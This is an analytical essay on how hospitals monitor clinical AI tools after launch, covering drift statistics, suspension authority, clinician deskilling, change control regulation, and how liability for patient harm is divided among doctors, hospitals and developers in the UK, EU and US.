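Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of true cases it needs is:

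n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

n = [(1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.458) / 0.10]² ≈ 137

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The value 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power.

All 137 patients must have the condition. The hospital needs records from about 2,000 patients if 7% of them have sepsis, and about 13,700 if 1% do. By the time it has 137 cases, the weakened model would have missed about 41 of them, compared with 27 at its old sensitivity. The calculation treats the original 80% sensitivity as exact. If that figure also came from a sample, the hospital would need about 294 cases from each period.

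A large hospital system such as Mass General Brigham would see 137 sepsis cases in about four days. But the system recorded only one case in maternity care, where no realistic period of monitoring would reveal a fall in sensitivity. Staff who review only the alerts can calculate the positive predictive value, but to estimate sensitivity they must also check some patients who had no alert, to find cases the model missed.

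A hospital can't simply repeat the same test every month, because a 5% risk of a false alarm each time would add up to a 46% chance of at least one in a year. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews the diverse methods researchers have described for this kind of monitoring. A common one in industry is the control chart, which plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a limit wide enough to allow for chance.

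Suppose the hospital confirms 50 sepsis cases a month and the tool's expected sensitivity is 80%. The standard error of the monthly sensitivity is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. Control charts usually set the limit three standard errors from the expected value, so the lower limit here is 63%. A false alarm would occur about once in 30 years. But if the true sensitivity fell to 70%, the chance of an alarm in any month would be only 14%, so the fall would go unnoticed for about seven months on average.

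A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects a modest, lasting fall in sensitivity faster because it adds up the evidence from every case. In a simple version, each missed case adds 3 points, each caught case subtracts 1, and the total never drops below zero. Ten cases subtract 2 points on average when sensitivity is 80%, but add 2 when it falls to 70%. With an alarm at 30 points, the chart would detect that fall after about 118 cases, or a little over two months. It would also raise a false alarm every four or five years, which seems well worth accepting for the faster detection.

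### Who may switch the tool off

An alarm only helps if someone can act on it. Any doctor can ignore an advisory tool for one patient, but a fault that affects every patient calls for someone with the authority to suspend the tool throughout the hospital at any hour. A sensible arrangement would let the senior doctor on duty suspend it at once and require the clinical safety officer to approve its return. A dose that breaks a hard limit should trigger suspension the first time, while a slow decline in sensitivity leaves time to look for the cause.

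The hospital also needs a fallback in case it has to stop using the current version. Participants at the MHRA workshop discussed returning to an earlier version, switching to another AI tool or working without AI. They warned that the last option may be unrealistic once staffing and ways of working have adapted to the software.

Hospitals seem to prepare less well for monitoring a tool than for buying it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two NHS deployments and found that procurement and information governance were relatively complete when the tools went live or the pilots began, but local validation, staff readiness, monitoring and rules for stopping were less complete.

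There is also little evidence that clinicians keep a role after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and early testing. The article does not identify the review, so the finding is hard to check. Its headline also overstates the finding, because the lack of any mention of oversight in a study does not prove there was none, especially if the researchers wrote the study soon after launch.

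Still, the finding fits the advice developers receive. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications with guidance on developing and evaluating decision support, and found no suggestion in any of them to involve health professionals in surveillance once a product was on the market. The omission is strange because a bedside nurse may notice that alerts have started arriving too late, long before the delay appears on a chart.

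### When a prevented event looks like a false alarm

Before launch, testers can compare a model's warnings with what happened to the patients, but after launch, clinicians act on the warnings and change what happens. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate under usual care. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and staff prevent half of the 40 from deteriorating.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
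|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model performs equally well in both columns, and in the second it has helped 20 patients. Yet a control chart would show a larger fall in sensitivity than the one the hospital was looking for. If staff later began to ignore the alerts, the apparent sensitivity would return to 80% and the model would seem to have recovered.

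Retraining can turn this illusion into a real fault. The new records would include patients with worrying measurements who came to no harm because the tool's warnings prompted staff to act. A model trained on those records could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

The bias can also make a hospital's figures too high, because an alert may prompt the tests and treatment that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, as Wong and colleagues acknowledged. The hospital therefore can't correct its figures by assuming that they are always too low.

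The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model on them. In the example, if one alert in ten were withheld, staff would get no warning about four patients who were going to deteriorate, and two of those patients would suffer an event that staff could have prevented. The process would also be slow, because the hospital would need about 27,400 patients to collect 137 cases unaffected by alerts. Withholding alerts is defensible while nobody knows whether they help, but much less so once they are known to help.

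A hospital can get some of the same information by launching the tool on one ward at a time while running the model silently on the others for comparison. Once every ward has the tool, reviewers can instead read the records of a sample of patients, without knowing who had an alert, and judge who was deteriorating before treatment began. The reviewers will sometimes be wrong, but the hospital avoids counting every successful treatment as a false alarm.

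Analysts can also use statistical adjustment to compare similar patients who did and did not receive treatment after an alert, but they must assume that the records capture why some patients were treated and others were not. The off-policy evaluation of the AI Clinician relied on much the same assumption, and it is no safer here. For routine monitoring, it is probably best to track inputs and scores continuously and have people review a regular sample of records.

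### Whether clinicians lose their own skill

A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors, or to take over when it fails, needs them to work well without it. The best-known evidence that this ability can decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). A higher rate reduces later bowel cancer and deaths, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

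In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 of these examinations before and 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of detection were 31% lower.

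The doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to software pointing out growths. But the study was observational and compared two short periods in one country. According to the review, changes over time, seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. The speed of the decline is another reason for caution, since experienced doctors seem unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months through lack of practice alone. A change in attention could happen that fast, and might also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

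*Augmentation or erosion* found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI. There is some evidence of skill gain among beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The two results are compatible, because software that points out growths could help a beginner learn what to look for while making an expert less alert.

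Judging a possible loss of skill also means considering the software's benefits. Randomised trials found that AI raised detection, but more recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on this effect. If a hospital uses AI for only some of its colonoscopies, a decline in detection in the rest could outweigh a small gain in those done with AI.

Few hospitals could detect such a decline. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department would need about 825 unassisted colonoscopies from each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 after, too few to show which of them had got worse. A department can at least keep some sessions free of AI, so that doctors can practise unassisted and their performance can be measured. If a tool gives a diagnosis or a dose, the department can record the clinician's own answer before showing the tool's advice, which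 gives a record of unassisted performance in every case.

### Safety cases updated from live data

Habli and colleagues wanted developers to revise a safety case once the tool was in use. A dynamic safety case does this by linking each claim to a live measurement, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer counts as supported. Suppose the developers of the sepsis dosing model had improved it until the earlier argument held at launch. The model would then be within its 3% limit, doctors would stop at least 95% of the sudden changes it recommended, and the total would be below the hospital's limit of 2 per 1,000 patients.

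In one month, a group of hospitals has 400 sepsis patients. The model recommends a sudden change for 20 of them, and doctors stop 17 of those changes. Three get through, or 7.5 per 1,000 patients, so the top claim is now in doubt. The model's result is more worrying than the doctors'. If the model's true rate were still 3%, it would make 20 or more such recommendations in only about 2% of months. If doctors were still stopping 95%, they would miss three or more out of 20 about 8% of the time, so their result could more easily be due to chance.

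These figures also show that a simple rule for withdrawing the tool, such as suspending it if sudden changes exceed 3% of patients in any month, must allow for chance. A model with a true rate of exactly 3% would break that rule in about 40% of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A model with a true rate of 2% would break it in about 6% of months, so the hospital should either require a true rate well below 3% or set the alarm somewhat above 3%.

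The part of the safety argument that relies on doctors is harder to keep up to date, because a safer model gives them fewer chances to show that they are checking. At a rate of 3% among 400 patients a month, they would see 12 sudden changes a month. To be 95% confident that doctors stop at least 95% of these changes, the hospital would need to see them stop 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), which would take about five months. If the developers added a hard limit that blocked every sudden change, doctors would never see one, and only a simulation could test whether they would stop it.

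Live measurements also cover only the hazards the team thought of. A screen that shows every claim as green can encourage the same complacency as the Nimrod's long flying record did. The team therefore needs to be able to use incident reports to add new claims to the safety case, as well as to change the status of old ones.

### Updates approved in advance

When monitoring shows that a model has drifted, the developer will usually want to retrain it. The retrained model is in some respects a new product, but a full regulatory review of every update could leave hospitals using a worse model while they wait. The FDA deals with this by reviewing a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The developer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current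 version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: a description of the permitted modifications, the developer's method for making them and testing them against acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on new records from adults if sensitivity stayed at 80% or more. Extending the model to children would fall outside the plan because it would change the tool's intended use.

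*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

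If each update is compared only with the previous version and may be 2 percentage points worse, five updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70% without any of them failing the check. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this for patients as a whole, but its subgroup check uses the previous version, so results for a small group could in principle still worsen slightly with each update. Participants at the MHRA workshop wanted developers to track such cumulative change and define when it should trigger a full reassessment.

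An update can also make the tool more accurate but less safe to use. Nurses who have learned that the old model raises false alarms after surgery know when to doubt it, but a new version may make mistakes in other situations. The workshop's participants noted that even a small change to the display, such as a shifted decimal point, can cause harm. They also thought changes that reduced human oversight were more likely to need reassessment.

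Language models add a further difficulty because the hospital's software may run on a general model that another company maintains. Participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the instructions given to the model, as long as performance stayed within set bounds. They considered switching to a new version of the underlying model riskier and usually outside a plan's scope. Such an update is also harder to test because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A second model can grade the answers, but it may share the first model's weaknesses.

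These plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices it examined from 2024 (16.7%), and more than half of those 28 were radiology devices. A plan also depends on good monitoring. If a developer retrained the sepsis model on outcomes that its own alerts had changed, the update could follow the plan exactly and still train the model not to flag patients who needed help. In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that covers monitoring for data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

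### The National Commission's proposals in the UK

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which took evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported a year later. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life instead of approval at a single point in time. It also wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents.

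For new AI models, the Commission recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the developer would have to show that it was safe and effective in practice before receiving fuller authorisation. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, this early stage could take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready. Utah's pilots for prescription renewals already work in a similar way.

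A supervised stage is a sensible way to collect evidence that tests on past records cannot provide. But unlike a driving instructor, who can see the road and has a brake pedal, a doctor supervising an opaque model may not notice that it is going wrong. The supervised stage should therefore measure how often clinicians catch the model's errors as well as how often it makes them. Its length also matters, because a short period without failures cannot rule out rare ones.

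The Commission found that current rules make it hard to keep models up to date, and asked the MHRA for a clear way to authorise changes in advance. It also proposed more regular reporting of performance, a route for manufacturers to report that a model is getting worse, and fines for those that break the law. HTN reports that contracts should set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital each provide, so that frontline staff do not have to manage all the risks after launch.

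It is uncertain whether hospitals can do their share of the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supported the Commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. The survey by Oskrochi and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because an organisation that cannot find a tool's original safety case will struggle to keep it up to date.

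The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but some of its commitments are firmer than others. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets deadlines of December 2026 for draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices and spring 2027 for a full timetable. The government has committed only to exploring new pathways for staged authorisation. The MHRA has also opened a third phase of the AI Airlock, funded for three years, in which developers will test ways of monitoring real products after launch. The MHRA supports change control plans in principle, but the UK's medical device regulations do not yet formally provide for them.

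## Who answers for harm when control is partial

Some patients will be harmed after a clinician follows a tool's advice, however closely the hospital monitors the tool. Somebody then has to compensate them and account for what happened.

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis dosing tool at A1, so a doctor writes every order. The tool has the same five dose bands as the model that Jia and colleagues redesigned, plus a hard limit that blocks any change in vasopressor above 0.75 µg/kg/min. One night a junior doctor is covering two units. A patient is receiving 0.04 µg/kg/min and the tool recommends 0.786. The change is 0.746, so the software does not block it. The doctor orders the dose and the nurse sets the pump. The patient's blood pressure rises sharply, and the patient has a stroke.

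Moral responsibility traditionally requires both control and knowledge. Each party had some of both.

| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Whether to order the dose | That 0.786 is a high dose and the jump is large, but not why the model chose it |
| Hospital | Whether to use the tool, who was on duty and how it trained them | That doctors miss some unsafe advice, and how often its own doctors do, if it had tested them |
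| Developer | The model, the dose bands and the limit | That the bands allow a jump of 0.746, and how often the model recommends one |
| Safety engineer | The hazard analysis and tests, but usually not the decision to release | That the limit would not block this jump |

The doctor had the last chance to prevent the stroke and some reason to act, since the dose was visibly high. The developer knew more about the fault and could have fixed it months earlier by lowering the limit. The engineer may have asked for that change and been overruled by a manager with a release date to meet. In that case, the engineer, like the doctor, had a duty to keep patients safe but only part of the power to do so. The hazard log should therefore record who rejected the request.

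The balance of responsibility would shift if the tool had used another patient's blood results and recommended 0.27, a much more ordinary dose, because the doctor would have had far less reason to question it.

### The liability sink

The law does not have to divide blame in proportion to control. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In their comparison, the clinician absorbs liability for the model's advice but has little influence over how the model produced it.

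Their argument depends on whom an injured patient in England could most easily sue. To win a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient must show that the care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the injury. The hospital then pays, because an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence. This gives the patient a defendant with money, but the claim still depends on finding the doctor at fault. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but would need more evidence.

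A claim against the developer is harder still. The patient must identify and prove a defect, which takes costly expertise when the model is opaque. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software, and Lawton and colleagues explain that software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Act. Courts assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so the assessment excludes later updates. Producers can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A doctor found liable can ask the developer to contribute, but must first show that the developer is liable too, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims.

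In the stroke case, the gap in the limit is simple to describe once found, but the patient's lawyer would probably need the developer's files to find it. The doctor's order, by contrast, is in the patient's notes.

Lawton and colleagues compare this with driving. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, yet the driver would probably be liable under a fault-based system like the UK's. The comparison overstates the problem for an advisory tool, since a doctor has minutes to consider a dose. It fits better at A3, where a nurse might have to take over a pump that has already delivered the drug.

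Lawton and colleagues predict the liability sink from the structure of the law and do not count cases in which it has happened. Lawton, an NHS doctor, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. When an NHS hospital doctor is liable, the employer normally pays the damages, but the doctor still bears the finding of fault and the distress. Clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. They often cope by learning from the mistake, which is difficult when nobody can explain it, and Lawton and colleagues fear that many will instead learn to switch the tool off.

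The paper's preferred remedy is to redesign the tools. For a patient with diabetes, software might predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and leave the clinician and patient to choose together. It would then be fairer for the clinician to accept liability for the choice. This redesign would help most where the options involve trade-offs, because otherwise the clinician may simply pick the option with the best predicted result.

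### Why clinicians should stay answerable

There is a good case for keeping some liability with clinicians. They can see the patient, they can refuse the advice, and they still owe the patient a professional duty when they use software. The doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, so their control is at least partly effective. If they faced no consequences for approving a dangerous dose, some might check less carefully. Patients also need someone who can explain a decision to them, and the doctor who made it is better placed to do that than a developer in another country.

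Negligence law requires only reasonable care. The law firm Capsticks' *Accelerating AI in the NHS* advises that a healthcare provider would be hard to fault if its staff had used AI correctly and taken all reasonable measures. A doctor who followed plausible advice after sensible checks may therefore have a defence. But if that defence succeeds and a claim against the developer fails, no one compensates the injured patient, and the liability sink becomes a liability gap.

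These arguments justify holding doctors to account for errors that a competent doctor would notice, but not for errors hidden inside the model. The stroke case is uncomfortable because the error was visible but the conditions made it hard to notice. English courts judge doctors by the post they hold and do not lower the standard for inexperience. The junior doctor's inexperience and divided attention might therefore be a weak defence in a claim against the doctor, even though the hospital could have done something about both.

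### The National Commission and the reply from doctors' defenders

The UK's National AI Commission took up liability early, and its minutes record that members agreed unclear liability was "a significant blocker" to adoption. In its call for evidence, the Commission asked whether existing liability law was adequate, and the MHRA (2026) then published a summary of 761 responses.

Three-quarters of patients and members of the public called the law insufficient, meaning unfit for AI. Half of health professionals and 49% of healthcare providers agreed, while another 36% and 33%, respectively, saw only gaps. Industry respondents were less critical, with 62% seeing gaps and 14% satisfied with current law. The respondents volunteered, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but even in industry most respondents thought the law left some uncertainty.

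The call for evidence also asked who should be liable, for example when a professional overrides a tool that is right or follows one that is wrong. Some respondents chose the professional, some the provider and some the manufacturer, and many wanted liability shared among them. One industry organisation proposed dividing responsibility "based on who controls what". Health professionals stressed that they should remain accountable for clinical judgement.

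The Commission's report of 10 September 2026 recognised the risk of clinicians becoming a liability sink, according to Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims. The Commission said professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. HTN reports that the Commission also proposed that manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. The Commission asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

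Medical Protection welcomed the point about liability sinks but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law. It argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to control or reduce the risk, and that clearer liability would encourage developers to design safer tools. It has an obvious interest in moving blame away from doctors, but its criticism seems right. A contract between a hospital and a developer can settle who repays whom, but the injured patient did not sign it, and the patient's lawyer has the same reasons to pursue the doctor first.

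Other bodies are trying to clarify the existing law. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI on the same day as the Commission's report. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a legal taskforce chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient therefore cannot sue the tool itself.

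### The revised EU directive

The European Union has made the change that Medical Protection wants. Its revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, on which the British Act is based. Product liability is strict, so the patient need not prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury.

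The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. If the stroke happened in a member state, and the tool went on sale there after the changeover, the claim might proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the record of the recommended dose.
2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and the hazard log. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
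3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the stroke, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.
4. If the tool was defective, the developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the doctor also made a mistake. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

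Developers also remain liable for defects that arise after sale because of updates they control or because they failed to supply updates needed for safety, a rule suited to models that drift.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong recommendation is not always a defect, since no sepsis model is always right. The developer would argue that nobody should expect perfect doses from a tool that only advises doctors. The patient would answer that a limit meant to block dangerous jumps should have blocked this one. The patient's argument seems stronger here, but it would be much weaker if the model had simply misjudged a difficult patient.

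National law governs a doctor's negligence, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases. Developers can defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. The Comité de Bioética de España (2026) warned in a joint opinion with its Portuguese and Italian counterparts that the EU's rules on data, devices and AI risk leaving gaps in liability.

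### American malpractice law

American malpractice law is mostly state law, and courts have decided few cases involving AI. A patient must generally show that the doctor departed from the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in that specialty would have done, and that this caused the injury. Following a tool's advice does not excuse a departure. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm the standard treatment, even when following unusual advice would have been better for the patient.

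Hospitals can be liable for their employees and for carelessly choosing or maintaining a tool. Claims against developers face obstacles because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and because the "learned intermediary" doctrine often lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The FDA's exemption for decision support might make the doctor's legal position worse, because the developer of an exempt tool could argue that the doctor should have reviewed the basis of the recommendation.

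Contracts can shift the cost further. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026), a doctor's commentary, warns colleagues against clicking "I agree" on software terms without reading them. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such a clause makes one party cover another's losses, so a vendor could use it to pass the cost of its own errors to a clinic. The framework is a proposal and does not bind courts.

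### How mock jurors judge doctors

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each person in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

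When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care. This is reassuring for doctors who follow unusual but sound advice, but less so for patients, because it suggests that a doctor who rejects a strange recommendation may get little credit for caution if the patient then does badly.

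Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in NEJM AI, asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit over a brain bleed or lung cancer that a radiologist had missed. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
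| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with using no AI, since the differences between the two could be due to chance. Overruling a correct AI was clearly worse. Other participants also learned how often the AI made errors, which tended to help the radiologist. Hospitals that measure their tool's false alarms may therefore help their doctors defend themselves in court as well as care for patients.

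Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. The results also apply poorly to England, where a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

### What each rule encourages people to do

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to agree with the AI as protection against lawsuits. Suppose a radiologist overrules 1,000 alerts and is wrong about 20 of them. If all 20 patients sued and jurors voted as they did over the brain bleed, about 15 votes in 20 would favour the patient, compared with 11 without the AI. The radiologist could avoid this risk by ordering another scan for all 1,000 patients. The other 980 would have an unnecessary test, but few of them would sue. The hospital's records would then show the radiologist usually agreeing with the AI, which could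 look like evidence that the tool works well.

A rule that punished doctors for following wrong advice would push them to ignore the tool or refuse to use it. Mello and Guha (2024) warn that exaggerated fears of liability can make doctors and hospitals too cautious about AI, even though older decision-support software has helped to prevent injuries. Doctors who face blame whether they follow or overrule a tool may concentrate on protecting themselves, for example by adding a standard sentence to every record saying that they exercised independent judgement. The management researcher Shefali Patil says that AI is forcing physicians "to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can’t fully explain" (quoted in Medical Economics, 2025).

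Hospital liability gives managers a reason to test how well doctors review the system's outputs and to provide enough staff for that review. It also tempts them to issue a policy that doctors must verify every output, which costs almost nothing and moves the blame back to the doctor. A court or regulator could discourage this by asking whether the hospital gave doctors enough time to comply.

Strict liability for developers is the most promising of these rules for the stroke case, because the developer could have prevented the injury at the lowest cost. But some developers would add so many warnings that doctors stopped reading them, or define the intended use so narrowly that hospitals routinely went beyond it.

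The EU's disclosure rule could also discourage safety engineers from recording hazards. If an engineer writes "a jump of 0.746 would pass this limit" in the hazard log, a future claimant could use the entry as evidence, so a manager worried about liability may prefer to leave it out. That would be bad engineering, because the entry might have persuaded someone to lower the limit before the patient had a stroke. It would also be a poor legal strategy, because a developer with no record of the hazard would struggle to convince a court that it had looked for one.
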